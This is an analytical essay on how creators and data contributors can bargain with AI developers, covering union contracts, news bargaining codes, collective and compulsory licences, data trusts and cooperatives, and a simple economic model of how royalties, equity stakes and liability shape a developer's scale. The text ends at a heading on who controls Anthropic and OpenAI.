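The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) recommends that Congress consider letting rights holders "collectively negotiate compensation from AI providers, without incurring antitrust liability". This would remove the legal risk that stops independent sellers from organising. But the framework also says that such a law "should not address when or whether such licensing is required".

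The administration also believes that training on copyrighted material is lawful, and wants Congress to leave the question to the courts. If the courts agree, musicians would have the right to bargain jointly over a permission AI companies don't need. They could still sell things developers can't scrape, such as unreleased recordings or high-quality studio files. If the courts rule against the developers, the exemption would be far more valuable, because a joint refusal could stop a company from lawfully training on the group's music.

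The framework mentions only compensation, although Congress could also let groups negotiate audits or limits on use. Vincent and colleagues suggest that states could help contributors bargain, because federal antitrust law generally doesn't apply to joint selling that a state itself requires and supervises. This rule comes from a 1943 case about California raisins. The framework also asks Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, which could prevent states from helping contributors in this way.

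Congress could deal with disclosure separately. The TRAIN Act would let copyright holders see training records to find out whether a developer used their work (Giella, 2026, *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*). Giella also lists voluntary, collective and compulsory licences among the options for the Congress that begins in January 2027. Access to records would help authors who never joined a group and give groups the evidence they need to enforce contracts.

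### What the writers' and actors' unions won

Film and television writers can bargain jointly because they work as employees. The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023. Under the resulting contract, studios can't reduce writers' pay or credit for working from an AI-written draft. Studios also have to identify any AI-generated material they give writers, and can't require writers to use AI.

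The contract did not settle whether studios may use scripts to train AI. The union reserved the right to argue that they may not, but it didn't win a ban or a fee. Studios usually own the scripts, so writers also depend on them to act against other companies that train on them. In December 2024 the union complained to the studios that they had done nothing to stop technology companies from training on its members' work.

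The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for 118 days in 2023 and won rules on digital replicas, which are computer-generated versions of a performer's face or voice. A studio must get the performer's consent and describe how it will use the replica. A studio that makes a replica during a production and uses it there in place of the actor must pay for the days the actor would have worked. The union won less on wholly artificial characters that don't resemble any particular person, for which a studio must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain.

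Both unions renewed these agreements in 2026. The main limitation is still that the agreements are with studios. An AI developer that hasn't signed one has no duty under it to disclose which films it trained on or to stop using them.

SAG-AFTRA's 2025 agreement with video game companies contains perhaps the most interesting conduct term, which lets performers suspend their consent to the use of their replicas for new material during a strike. This addresses the problem of data that a company has already copied, because the company still has the recordings but can't lawfully use them to replace the performers on strike.

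The unions' power came mostly from withholding labour. A studio needed actors on set the following week and couldn't finish the film with old performances from its archive. That helps to explain why the unions won terms that few groups of data contributors have, and why authors of finished books may struggle to do the same. Annotators and others who produce new data for AI companies are in a position closer to the actors', although many are contractors and would need an exemption to bargain collectively.

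### News bargaining in Australia and Canada

Australia's 2021 news bargaining code allows the government to designate a platform, which must then negotiate with news publishers and accept final-offer arbitration if talks fail. Facebook responded by blocking news in Australia for about a week, until the government softened the law. Google and Facebook then signed deals with publishers, together reportedly worth more than A$200 million a year.

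They did so to avoid designation. The government had designated neither company by March 2024, when Facebook's owner, Meta, announced that it would not renew its deals. The government responded that December with a plan to charge large platforms whether or not they carried news, so that they could not avoid paying by blocking it. The charge would be lower for platforms that paid publishers.

The code raised a lot of money, but its effects were uneven. Small regional newspapers got deals by negotiating as a group, which Australian competition authorities allowed. Facebook refused to negotiate with some other outlets, including the public broadcaster SBS. The deals were confidential, so outsiders couldn't check how much of the money paid for journalism.

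The code's conduct terms had no effect during this period because the government designated no platforms. A designated platform would have had to warn publishers about major changes to how it ranked news. The platforms paid publishers but kept full control over their rankings.

Canada passed a similar law in 2023, and Meta has blocked news there since that August. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, which a single organisation divides among news outlets. The companies' responses probably differed because a search engine is much less useful without news, while Facebook could fill the space with other posts. An AI company that sells answers about current events is more like Google, but one that sells a coding assistant could give up news as easily as Meta did.

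### Collective and compulsory licences in Europe and India

European musicians have long licensed their songs through collecting societies, and some of these societies have begun to cover AI. In September 2025 the Swedish society STIM launched a licence that lets AI companies train on its members' music in return for fees and a share of revenue. Licensees have to use software that traces how the music influences what their models generate. The payments depend on this tracing, which is still hard to do accurately.

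GEMA, the German collecting society, proposed in 2024 that generative music companies pay 30% of their net income. It also sued OpenAI, and in November 2025 a Munich court ruled that the company had infringed the copyright in nine German songs because its models had memorised the lyrics and could reproduce them. The ruling was open to appeal, but it gave GEMA leverage that a joint refusal to license alone could not, since OpenAI already had the lyrics.

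Some European countries let a collecting society license the work of non-members too, unless they opt out. With this "extended" licence, a company doesn't have to find millions of separate owners. Spain's government proposed one for AI training in late 2024 and withdrew it in January 2025 after objections from creators, many of whom didn't want an organisation to give permission on their behalf. Including people automatically can make a group large enough to bargain, but the group then represents some who would have refused.

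In December 2025, an Indian government committee recommended a compulsory licence that would let developers train on any lawfully accessed copyrighted work, and creators could not refuse. Developers would pay a share of their revenue to a central body, at a rate set by a government-appointed committee.

A compulsory licence prevents defection because nobody can sell separately or undercut the official rate. It also protects small creators whom a developer would otherwise ignore. But, like the licence Schneier and Raghavan proposed, it takes away contributors' power to withhold their work.

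### Who has to follow the terms

| Arrangement | Money terms | Conduct terms | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| US writers, 2023 | Protection of pay and credit | Disclosure of AI drafts; no forced use of AI | Studios |
| US screen actors, 2023 | Pay for digital replicas | Consent to replicas | Studios |
| US video game actors, 2025 | Pay for digital replicas | Consent, which performers can suspend in a strike | Game companies |
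| Australian news deals, 2021 | Payments to publishers | The code's notice rule never took effect | Google and Meta |
| STIM's licence, 2025 | Fees and a share of revenue | Tracing of outputs | AI companies that sign |
| India's proposal, 2025 | A share of revenue | No right to refuse | Developers that train on copyrighted work |

The groups that gained the most control over companies' conduct bargained with companies that use AI, while those that dealt with technology companies mostly got money. STIM's licence is a partial exception because it includes a tracing rule, but a developer can avoid that rule by not signing, unless a court decides that the developer needs the licence.

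Financial terms can still have some effect on conduct. A royalty on each generated song makes songs more expensive to generate, so a company will probably produce fewer of them. But it won't stop the company from generating a song that imitates a particular singer if customers will pay enough.

A conduct term also needs a penalty that deters the developer from breaking it. One such penalty is to withhold the group's new data, which the group can do without waiting for a court. A duty to retrain the model would be harsher, but it could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so the developer would fight it for years. Groups that supply current material can therefore enforce their terms much more easily than authors whose books were used to train a model long ago.

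## Data trusts and data cooperatives

A group that bargains with AI developers needs someone to negotiate for it, look after its data and check that developers keep their promises. In a data trust, a trustee does this work and owes the members a strict legal duty of loyalty. In a data cooperative, the members run the organisation themselves. Either can charge a developer for data without taking a stake in the developer.

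### Trusts, cooperatives and companies that borrow the name

English trust law grew out of the Crusades, when landowners transferred their estates to caretakers before leaving and some returned to find the caretakers claiming the land. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Exploring legal mechanisms for data stewardship* (2021) describes how the courts sided with the owners. This created a relationship in which a trustee holds rights for the benefit of someone else, the beneficiary.

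In a data trust, a trustee usually holds the rights that data protection law gives people over their personal data, such as the right to get a copy, move it to another service or have it erased. The people who place these rights in the trust are normally also its beneficiaries. The trust's founding deed sets out what the trustee should use the rights for.

The trustee may earn a fee but may not otherwise profit from the trust or let their own interests conflict with the members'. If members sue, the trustee has to prove they acted loyally. An ordinary duty of care is weaker because it only requires reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm.

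The members of a cooperative, rather than a trustee, decide who may use the data. Each member has one vote, and the members share any surplus. This gives them more control than a trust does, but it takes more of their time, and a majority can outvote members who have a particular reason to worry about privacy. The two forms can overlap, because a trust's deed can require the trustee to consult members constantly.

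In 2018 Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed a "civic data trust" to oversee data from the sensors it planned to install in a waterfront district of Toronto. In its 2019 master plan, Sidewalk renamed this the Urban Data Trust and acknowledged that it would not be a trust in the legal sense. The body would have approved or rejected plans to collect data in the district, but residents would not have transferred any rights to it. Ann Cavoukian, a privacy adviser to the company, had already resigned because Sidewalk would not force other companies to remove identifying details as they collected the data. Sidewalk dropped the proposed body in October 2019 and, citing economic uncertainty, the whole project in May 2020.

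### Delacroix and Lawrence's competing trusts

The best-known proposal for true data trusts is *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019), by Delacroix, a legal scholar, and Lawrence, a computer scientist. They note that people give away data in small pieces every day. Each piece reveals little, but together they reveal a great deal, and almost nobody has the time to manage them. Consent forms only let people accept or leave. Delacroix and Lawrence think owning the data wouldn't help much, because one person's data often concerns other people too. They compare it to a river, where each landowner's use affects everyone downstream.

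One proposal is for people to pool the rights over their data in a trust with an independent trustee. There would be many trusts with different aims. One might give data freely to medical researchers, another might seek the highest price, and a third might share as little as possible. People could switch trusts whenever they changed their minds.

Delacroix and Lawrence reject the law professor Jack Balkin's alternative, under which companies that collect data would owe duties of loyalty to their users. They argue that a company can't serve both its users and its shareholders, and compare such a company to a doctor who owns shares in the maker of the drugs she prescribes. The same reasoning would disqualify a trustee who owned shares in an AI developer.

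The proposal doesn't resolve a problem with competition between trusts. Competition protects members from a bad trustee, since they can move to another trust. But trusts that represent similar people will undercut one another, like the owners of the two near-duplicate encyclopedias. A single large trust would avoid this, but its members couldn't switch to another if it served them badly.

Data trusts might attract few members. Delacroix and Lawrence worry that they would mainly help people who already understand the risks. They consider assigning everyone else to a publicly funded default trust, much as some countries automatically enrol workers in pensions, but advise great caution because the people enrolled would not have chosen the terms.

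### Whether anyone can hold data rights in trust

A 2019 legal report for the Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, concluded that nobody can hold data in trust because data is not property. Mills & Reeve's *Structure of a data trust* lists this among the main obstacles to data trusts. In Edwin Coe's *Key Takeaways Digital Assets Roundtable*, a lawyer at the firm says that under English law people can control data but not own it. A UK law passed in December 2025 confirmed that digital assets such as cryptocurrency can be property, but it did not extend this to information in general.

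Delacroix and Lawrence reply that a trustee holds a right, which need not be a right to property. When a solicitor holds a client's money in a bank account, for example, the trust contains a right to payment from the bank, not cash. English judges have even recognised a trust over contracts that the holder was not allowed to transfer. This seems a convincing answer to the property objection.

People may not be able to delegate their data rights to a trust or cooperative at all. The EU's main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), lets people appoint a nonprofit to file complaints and go to court for them. Delacroix and Lawrence accepted that the GDPR gave no similar power to delegate the rights of access, portability and erasure, and wanted legislators to add one. The 2020 draft of another EU law, the Data Governance Act, stated that people could not delegate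 their data rights to a cooperative. The final version states instead that people cannot waive those rights, which is less of an obstacle.

The Ada Lovelace Institute describes a workaround from the law professor Ben McFarlane. Each member keeps their rights but declares that they hold them for the trustee's benefit, and the trustee must use that benefit as the deed requires. However, a company could still insist on hearing from each member personally, and no court appears to have tested the idea.

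People can have someone else exercise their data rights without a trust. The UK's data protection regulator accepts requests from a solicitor or anyone else with the person's authority, and California's privacy law allows "authorised agents". Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit, runs an app that sends companies deletion requests on its users' behalf. But an agent acts for each person separately, whereas a trustee can pursue a common purpose under a court's supervision.

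These doubts matter less for authors, because copyright is property and collecting societies already manage it for their members. An author who has not signed away a book's copyright could place it in a trust now.

### How a trust would license data for training

Suppose 100,000 people with diabetes set up a trust to license their blood sugar readings and eye scans to companies that train diagnostic models.

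To join, each member has to obtain their data from clinics and app makers, which is possible but would be slow. The GDPR gives an organisation a month to reply. The right to receive data in a reusable format covers only what the person provided, and only where the organisation relies on consent or a contract to process it. The right of access covers more, but the data can arrive in any format. A 2018 study that Delacroix and Lawrence cite found that many organisations answered access requests inadequately.

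The trust deed sets conditions on how members' data can be used. For example, it might permit training models that detect eye disease but forbid using the data to price insurance. The deed can't bind people outside the trust. This matters most for genetic data, because a member's brother can sell his own data, which reveals much of the member's genome.

The trustee negotiates the licence. The trust would have some bargaining power, since developers want new readings every month and can't scrape them from the web. But if members are independent sellers, antitrust law may restrict what the trust can negotiate for them jointly.

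To monitor how its data is used, the trust could keep the data on its own servers and let the developer train the model there, which would give the trust a record of which data the developer used. But once the developer takes the finished model away, the trustee can't see whether an insurer is using it unless the licence lets the trustee audit the developer and its customers.

Paying members is relatively simple. If the licence earns $2 million a year and the trust costs $800,000 a year to run, the remaining $1.2 million, split equally among 100,000 members, gives each of them $12 a year. The trustee could also spend the money on research if the trust deed allows it.

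A data trust can't fully honor a member's withdrawal of consent after a model has been trained on their data. The trustee can delete the member's records from the server and keep them out of later training runs, but the existing model's weights still reflect them. The GDPR's right to erasure also has exceptions, including one for research that erasure would seriously impair.

A licence can limit how long a former member's data stays in use by requiring the developer to retire each model within a set period, such as two years after training. A member who leaves would then wait at most two years for the models trained on their data to be retired. The developer would pay less under such a licence, which would also have to forbid training a successor on the old model's answers. This seems more realistic than a promise to remove one person's influence from a model on request.

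For books and public posts, the arrangement fails earlier, at the negotiation, because a developer that already has the text and can lawfully train on it does not need an agreement with the trust.

### The British pilots

The Open Data Institute (ODI) ran three data trust pilots with UK government money between December 2018 and March 2019. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm that contributed to the 2019 legal report, the pilots covered food waste, wildlife recordings, and city data such as energy use and parking in Greenwich. The ODI reported "huge demand" for data trusts but found UK trust law unsuitable for them and recommended more work on corporate structures.

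None of the pilots tested Delacroix and Lawrence's idea. The ODI's *Data trusts in 2020* explains that the institute prefers to work with organisations that already hold data, so no individuals pooled their rights and nobody was paid. The pilots lasted four months and produced advice rather than working trusts. The Food Standards Agency's *Food Data Trust* (2021) planned another "trust" for organisations, which would be built from a company and contracts.

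*Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (Aapti Institute and Open Data Institute, 2021) surveyed 45 people working on data trusts and similar projects. It found optimism about the idea, but also that a project delivering every function of a data trust "remains a challenge".

### Cooperatives and indigenous licences

Data cooperatives have a longer record than data trusts because they don't depend on unsettled law. MIDATA, founded in Switzerland in 2015, lets people store copies of their health data and decide study by study whether researchers may use them. Several thousand people contributed to one project, on pollen allergies. MIDATA doesn't pay people for their data, partly to avoid pressuring those who need the money. It covers its costs from research projects. Driver's Seat, an American cooperative of ride-hailing drivers, analysed its members' data to help them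 earn more, so they benefited without having to find a buyer for the data.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, went further by building its own AI for speech recognition. In 2018 about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of speech in ten days to train it. Te Hiku's data licence, based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, requires projects that use the data to benefit Māori people. Te Hiku turned down a company that wanted to buy recordings of the language. It could afford to refuse because its funding came mostly from public sources, including a government grant of NZ$13 million.

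The licence let Te Hiku keep control of its own recordings, but it could not stop other companies from using Māori speech they found elsewhere. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech model released in 2022, on data that included 1,381 hours of Māori audio from the web, more than four times as much as Te Hiku's volunteers had recorded. Te Hiku objected that nobody had asked the community.

### Registered intermediaries in the EU

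Under the Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, organisations that connect data holders with data users must register and remain neutral. They may not use the data for their own purposes, which makes them similar to trustees. SealMetrics' *Data Intermediation Services* reports 27 registered providers, compared with an expected 100 to 150. SealMetrics, which sells web analytics software, blames the burden of registering. Another explanation is that neutral intermediaries have few sources of income besides fees, which few people have been willing to pay.

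The European Commission has proposed amendments, called the Digital Omnibus, that would repeal the Act and move its rules into another law. MediaLaws' *The Data Omnibus* explains that registration would become voluntary, but only registered providers could use the EU's official label, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis*, by the digital rights network EDRi, warns that the label could end up meaning little.

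Changes to the GDPR in the same package could matter more. EU governments agreed their negotiating position on October 21, 2026. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that this position would let companies use personal data to develop AI without consent if they have a "legitimate interest" in doing so. Many developers already rely on this argument, but its legality is disputed. If the position becomes law, a company training on its own users' data would not need a licence from their trust, and the users' right to move their data would not cover data processed on this basis. Users could still object to the processing, and a trustee could organise thousands of objections at once.

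Berjon's *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* also criticises the Commission's plans to narrow the right of access and the definition of personal data. Either change would leave a trust with fewer rights to exercise. The member states' position keeps the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027, so the proposals may still change.

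### Collectives that pay in tokens

Vana, an American start-up, runs a network on which people pool data and receive digital tokens in return. Its best-known group, formed in April 2024, asked Reddit users to request copies of their data from Reddit and upload them. About 140,000 people joined. Reddit banned the group's forum and accused Vana of exploiting a tool that exists to comply with privacy law. In 2025 Vana and another start-up, Flower AI, trained a language model called Collective-1, partly on data from Vana's users. It had 7 billion weights, far fewer than leading models.

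The Reddit group shows that people can use data rights to build a large dataset quickly. Selling it is harder because a developer can license the same public posts from Reddit. The group's advantage was having data that Reddit doesn't sell, such as private records of users' activity.

Tokens also bring back the conflict of interest that a trust is meant to avoid. A token's price rises if investors expect the collective to sell more data, so holders lose money when the collective turns down a sale on principle. Where votes depend on the number of tokens held, a few investors can outvote thousands of contributors. Tokens are also a risky form of payment. Vana's own token, launched in December 2024, lost most of its value within a year.

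### How the trustee earns a living

A data trust seems less likely than any other arrangement to tie its members to a company's growth. Its assets are rights over data, which it can license to many buyers or to none. If a developer pays a fixed fee, members receive the same amount even if the developer's share price doubles, and they lose nothing if a regulator later restricts the developer. Under the Clearview settlement, by contrast, class members would have received more if the company had grown.

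Whether members stay independent of the developer depends partly on what the trust accepts as payment. A developer short of cash might offer shares. The trustee's duty of loyalty wouldn't clearly prevent the trustee from accepting them, since they would belong to the members, and it might even push the trustee to protect their value afterwards. Some trusts for injured people have held shares in the company that injured them. A deed that aims to keep members independent should therefore prohibit payment in shares or as a percentage of the developer's revenue.

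It also depends on how the trustee is paid. Suppose a developer offers the diabetes trust $5 million a year for a licence that covers insurance pricing, or $2 million for one limited to diagnosis. The table shows what the trustee would earn.

| Source of the trustee's pay | Broad licence | Diagnosis only | No licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of licence fees | $500,000 | $200,000 | Nothing |
| Fixed salary, funded by licence fees | $300,000 | $300,000 | Nothing once savings run out |
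| $3 a year from each member | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Public grant or endowment | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |

A trustee paid on commission loses $300,000 a year by enforcing the limit on insurance. A fixed salary removes the temptation to ignore the limit, but the trustee is still under pressure to sign a deal because the trust will close without one. The trustee can refuse every offer only if members' fees or outside money fund the trust.

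Each of these funding sources has drawbacks. Members who pay fees may expect a return, and the Ada Lovelace Institute warns that this could push trusts towards the business models they were supposed to challenge. A trustee who relies on fees also gains from recruiting as many people as possible, perhaps by promising large payouts. A government that funds a trust could cut the grant if the trustee turned away a company the government favoured. An endowment is the safest source, but it would need $20 million to cover the trust's full costs of $800,000 a year at a 4% annual spending rate.

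Courts can remove a disloyal trustee, but only if someone notices the disloyalty. A member who receives $42 a year from the broad licence instead of $12 might never ask what the trustee gave up to get the higher payment.

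## How each kind of stake changes a developer's decisions

A data trust that charges a fixed fee gives its members no reason to want a developer to grow. It also gives the developer no reason to limit its use of the data, because the fee stays the same however widely the developer uses it. A payment makes a company more careful only if the payment rises when the company does more of what harms people, and most stakes aren't set up that way.

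### A company that chooses its scale

Suppose a company chooses a scale *x*, such as the number of faces in its database or the number of songs its model generates. Its revenue is 14x − x², because it has to cut its price to sell more. Its running costs are 4x. The harm to data contributors, such as lost privacy or lost sales, is also 4x. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

profit = (14x − x²) − 4x = 10x − x²

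Profit peaks at x = 5, where the company earns $25 million and does $20 million of harm. If the company also had to count the harm, it would maximise profit minus harm, 6x − x², and choose x = 3, where profit is $21 million and harm is $12 million. Cutting x from 5 to 3 costs the company $4 million and saves contributors $8 million.

The table shows what the company does under different arrangements when its owners care only about their own money. The 23% and 17% figures come from the Clearview settlement.

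| Arrangement | Scale chosen | Profit before payment | Payment to contributors | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 5 | $25 million | Nothing | $20 million |
| Lump sum of $6 million | 5 | $25 million | $6 million | $20 million |
| 23% non-voting stake | 5 | $25 million | $5.8 million | $20 million |
| 17% of revenue | 4.6 | $24.8 million | $7.3 million | $18.4 million |
| Royalty of $4 million per unit | 3 | $21 million | $12 million | $12 million |

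Neither the lump sum nor the non-voting stake changes the scale the developer chooses. The company owes the same lump sum at any scale. Under the non-voting stake, the founders keep 77% of the profit, and the scale that maximizes total profit also maximizes their share.

A revenue share slightly reduces the scale a company chooses, because the company gives up part of its income but still pays all of its costs. At scale x, an extra unit brings the company 0.83 × (14 − 2x) and costs it 4, so it stops at about 4.6. Contributors would need half of the revenue to bring the scale down to 3. If the product cost almost nothing to run, a revenue share would have almost no effect on scale.

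The royalty works because it equals the harm that each unit does. A royalty of *r* per unit leads the company to choose x = 5 − r/2, so even a royalty that is too low helps a little. But someone has to estimate the harm, and a flat royalty rewards a company only for doing less, not for taking more care. Suppose Clearview could halve the harm per unit by deleting the data of people who asked, at a cost of $0.5 million per unit. If the royalty stayed at $4 million, Clearview would gain nothing from this. If the royalty fell to $2 million for companies that passed an audit, Clearview would save $2 million per unit by spending $0.5 million.

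A stake fully protected against dilution would make it harder for a company to raise money. This would slow the company down, but it would limit spending on better security as much as spending on more scraping.

### If the people harmed had the votes

Now suppose that the contributors control the company. They receive a fraction *s* of the profit and bear a fraction *h* of the harm:

holders' gain = s(10x − x²) − 4hx

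This is largest at x = 5 − 2h/s, or at zero if that number is negative.

| Holders' share of profit | Holders' share of harm | Scale they choose |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | All | 0 |
| 50% | All | 1 |
| 100% | All | 3 |
| Any | None | 5 |

Holders who received 23% of the profit and bore all of the harm would close the company, because even the first units would earn them at most $2.3 million each and cost them $4 million each. They would choose 3 units only if their share of the harm equalled their share of the profit, as it does when they receive all of the profit and bear all of the harm. A public body that owned half of every company, like the commission in Sanders's bill, would choose 1 unit if it acted only for contributors, but it would also have to answer to users.

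A stake can also turn its holders against a restriction. The cut from 5 to 3 reduces profit by 4 and harm by 8, so a holder loses 4s and gains 8h. The holder is better off opposing the cut if:

4s > 8h, or h < s/2

In words, the holder's share of the harm must be less than half their share of the profit. A class that held 23% of the profit and bore all of the harm would not come close to meeting this condition. The people who file claims might meet it easily. If 125,000 of the 300 million people whose faces Clearview may have collected filed claims, and the harm fell equally on everyone, the claimants would bear 0.04% of it. After lawyers' fees, they would own 14% of the company. As a group they would lose money from the cut, and nearly all of its benefit would go to people who hadn't claimed.

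Voting doesn't fix this if a few holders suffer most of the harm. Suppose 1,000 people share a stake equally, but the police misidentify only 100 of them. The other 900 would vote for x = 5, even though the cut would make the group as a whole better off.

### What the model leaves out

The biggest omission is the benefit to users. If revenue is 14x − x² because the price is 14 − x, some users would have paid more than they were charged. Their total gain is x²/2, which is $12.5 million at a scale of 5 and $4.5 million at a scale of 3. Cutting the scale from 5 to 3 therefore costs users $8 million and the company $4 million, but saves contributors only $8 million. If everyone's gains and losses count equally, the best scale is 6, which is higher than the company would choose on its own. A cut from 5 makes sense only if the harm exceeds $5 million per unit.

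The model therefore shows which way each payment pushes a company, but not how large the company should be. A benefit to users also doesn't settle whether a company may use someone's photograph without asking, because most of the users who benefit are not the people whose photographs were used.

In the economic model, harm is also proportional to scale. But some harms depend mainly on a single decision, such as whether to sell a product to the police or release an AI model that can help someone build a weapon. A royalty per song or per search has little effect on decisions like these. The economic model also includes only one company, so no competitor takes over the customers it gives up.

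### The threat of losing equity

Once a company has given up a fixed stake, that stake doesn't change the company's scale. But founders who expect to lose part of their company if a court finds they broke the law may decide not to break it. This deterrent matters most for companies too poor to pay damages, which lawyers call "judgment-proof".

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because they can't lose more than they have. They therefore take too little care and do risky things they would avoid if they had to pay the full cost.

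The same thing happens in the model. Suppose the company is liable for all the harm it does but will have only $8 million when the judgment arrives. Harm beyond x = 2 costs it nothing more, so the liability works like a lump sum. The company chooses x = 5, pays the $8 million and keeps $17 million. It would choose x = 3, which leaves it with $9 million, only if it stood to lose more than $16 million at x = 5.

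Shavell found that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, where a company that takes proper care owes nothing. If the company were liable only for going above 3, it could keep the full $21 million by staying at 3, and the threat of losing anything over $4 million would be enough to keep it there. So a clear standard, such as a duty to get consent or honour opt-outs, can influence a start-up that is much too poor to pay for all the harm it might do. However, a court or legislature must decide where the limit lies.

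Shavell also considers making companies buy insurance, requiring them to hold a minimum amount of money, extending liability to others who can control them, regulating safety directly, and imposing criminal penalties, all of which have drawbacks. According to *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem* (Shavell, 2005), insurance and minimum asset requirements can keep companies with little money out of the market even when they would do more good than harm. Compulsory insurance also weakens the incentive to be careful if the insurer can't see how careful the company is. An insurer could check a developer's data licences fairly easily, but it would struggle to check what the developer's engineers had downloaded. Extending liability to large investors seems more promising for AI start-ups, because the investors have money and can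 often demand changes.

Equity gives a court something else to take. Most of a start-up's value lies in profits it hasn't earned yet, so a claim on its shares can be worth much more than its bank balance. Suppose a company would be worth *L* if it obeyed the law and *U* if it didn't, and that founders who break the law have a chance *q* of losing a fraction *s* of their shares. The threat deters them if:

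U × (1 − qs) < L

A certain loss of 23% would deter the founders only if breaking the law added less than 30% to the company's value. If the chance of that loss were one in two, the threshold would fall to 13%. The risk might deter a developer that can choose between pirated books and slightly more expensive legal ones. Clearview's product was the scraped photographs, so a lawful version might have been worth almost nothing, and no partial stake would have been enough to deter its founders.

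A 23% stake is also lenient compared with bankruptcy, in which founders usually lose all of their shares. If courts routinely approved equity settlements, founders would have less to fear from each lawsuit but might face more of them, since lawyers would have a reason to sue start-ups that have no cash. The deterrent effect could be about the same, because a one-in-ten chance of losing everything is an average loss of 10% of the company, and a one-in-two chance of losing 23% is an average loss of 11.5%.

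Courts could strengthen the threat by tying the size of the stake to the size of the violation. In the model, if founders knew from the start that they would lose 12% of the company for each unit of scale, they would choose a scale of about 3 and lose 36%. At a scale of 5, they would lose 60%. In the Clearview case, however, the two sides based the stake on what the company's investors would tolerate, not on how many faces the company had collected.

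### Shareholders who care about other people

The cases so far involve holders who care only about their own money and injuries. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, begin by observing that ordinary investors also care about strangers. Some pay more for electric cars or free-range chicken, so they may want the companies they own to give up some profit too.

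The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that companies should make as much money as possible within the law and let shareholders spend it on good causes themselves. Hart and Zingales accept this for charity, because shareholders can give money away as easily as a company can, but not for harms that only the company can prevent cheaply. For example, if Walmart's shareholders worry about mass shootings, it may be more effective for Walmart to stop selling high-capacity magazines than for shareholders to spend their dividends on gun control. Training data is often similar, because a shareholder can't use a dividend to remove a stranger's face from a database or a novel from a finished model.

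In their model, each shareholder gives harm to others a weight *λ* (lambda) between 0 and 1. A shareholder votes for the cleaner option if:

λ > profit given up ÷ harm avoided

For the cut from 5 to 3, the threshold is 4/8, or one half. Hart and Zingales assume that none of the harm falls on the shareholders themselves. If it does, as it would with data contributors, the two motives combine, and the holder votes for the cut if:

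λ + (1 − λ) × (h/s) > ½

Someone scores 0.51, and so narrowly favours the cut, if they give strangers a weight of 0.3 and their share of the harm is 0.3 times their share of the profit. Neither their concern for strangers nor their own share of the harm would be enough alone.

In this theory, shareholders feel responsible only for decisions they take part in. They will pay full price for shares in a polluting company when they have no say over the pollution, but may vote against it if given the chance. Contributors with a non-voting stake would never get that chance, so those who care about other people would have no more effect on the company than those who don't.

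A takeover can end a company's restraint even if its shareholders favour restraint. Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift". In the model above, the company is worth $21 million if it stays at 3 and $25 million at 5. A buyer could offer $23 million for all the shares and say that anyone who refuses will later have to sell at a price based on $22 million. Each small shareholder knows their decision will hardly affect the outcome, so they sell, although most of them might have voted against the change. Nobody has a financial reason to buy a company at 5 and move it to 3, since they would pay $25 million and end up with a company worth $21 million.

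This tactic is now difficult to use in the US, because courts have restricted such offers and companies have defences that force a buyer to win a vote. But the pressure to accept a high price remains. Ortutay quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis, who says Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Elon Musk's very high offer, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation would be freer to refuse. Hart and Zingales doubt that this legal form achieves much by itself, because courts rarely second-guess directors' decisions and a broad social purpose is hard to enforce.

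Competition can make shareholders more or less willing to choose the cleaner option. If rivals have already driven profits down, shareholders give up less by choosing it. But if a less careful rival takes the customers, the harm may continue or get worse. Hart and Zingales leave open whether it is acceptable to do something bad because others would do it anyway. AI developers face this problem with data, since one company's decision not to scrape a website doesn't stop others from scraping it.

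*The New Corporate Governance* (Hart and Zingales, 2022) reports that shareholders were increasingly pressing companies on social and environmental issues, sometimes at the expense of the share price. That fits the theory, but these shareholders have voting rights.

### Evidence from worker directors

No AI developer has given data contributors seats on its board. The closest well-studied case is probably Germany, where many workers elect some of their company's directors. Like data contributors, workers supply something the company needs and may have different goals than its shareholders.

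*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2020) used a change in German law to measure the effect of giving workers seats on a company's board. Until August 1994, all German stock corporations except some family-owned firms had to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards. The supervisory board appoints and dismisses the executives, sets their pay, and often has to approve large investments. A reform then removed the rule for new corporations with up to 500 employees but kept it for existing ones. The study compared corporations founded in the two years before the reform with those founded in the two years after. As a check, it made the same comparison for limited liability companies, which the reform didn't affect.

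The worker directors had little effect on pay. Estimates of the increase ranged from 0.4% to 2.3%, and the main comparison ruled out anything above about 4%. Workers' share of the company's income didn't rise. The companies owned more machinery and buildings and produced 2% to 8% more per worker, although some economists had predicted that worker directors would harm them.

*Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026) reports similarly modest results from Finland and France and suggests three reasons. First, worker directors are almost always in the minority, so shareholders can outvote them. Even in German companies with more than 2,000 employees, where workers elect half of the board, shareholders keep the deciding vote. Second, many European workplaces already consult their staff informally. Third, unions and labour laws may already deal with the problems worker directors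 would otherwise address.

These studies suggest that a few board seats would not get contributors a much larger payment. They are weaker evidence about safety or data practices, which they didn't measure. German wages depend heavily on industry-wide agreements, which one company's board doesn't negotiate, whereas a developer's board could decide to honour opt-outs.

The Finnish results are more encouraging. Companies and workers there negotiate the form of representation, which often gives workers information rather than power. Productivity rose, and wages rose slightly. Data contributors might likewise benefit from hearing about a developer's plans early, if the developer also benefits from telling them. But they are in a weaker position than workers, who see what happens inside the company every day and can stop work if the board ignores them.

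### Who controls Anthropic and OpenAI

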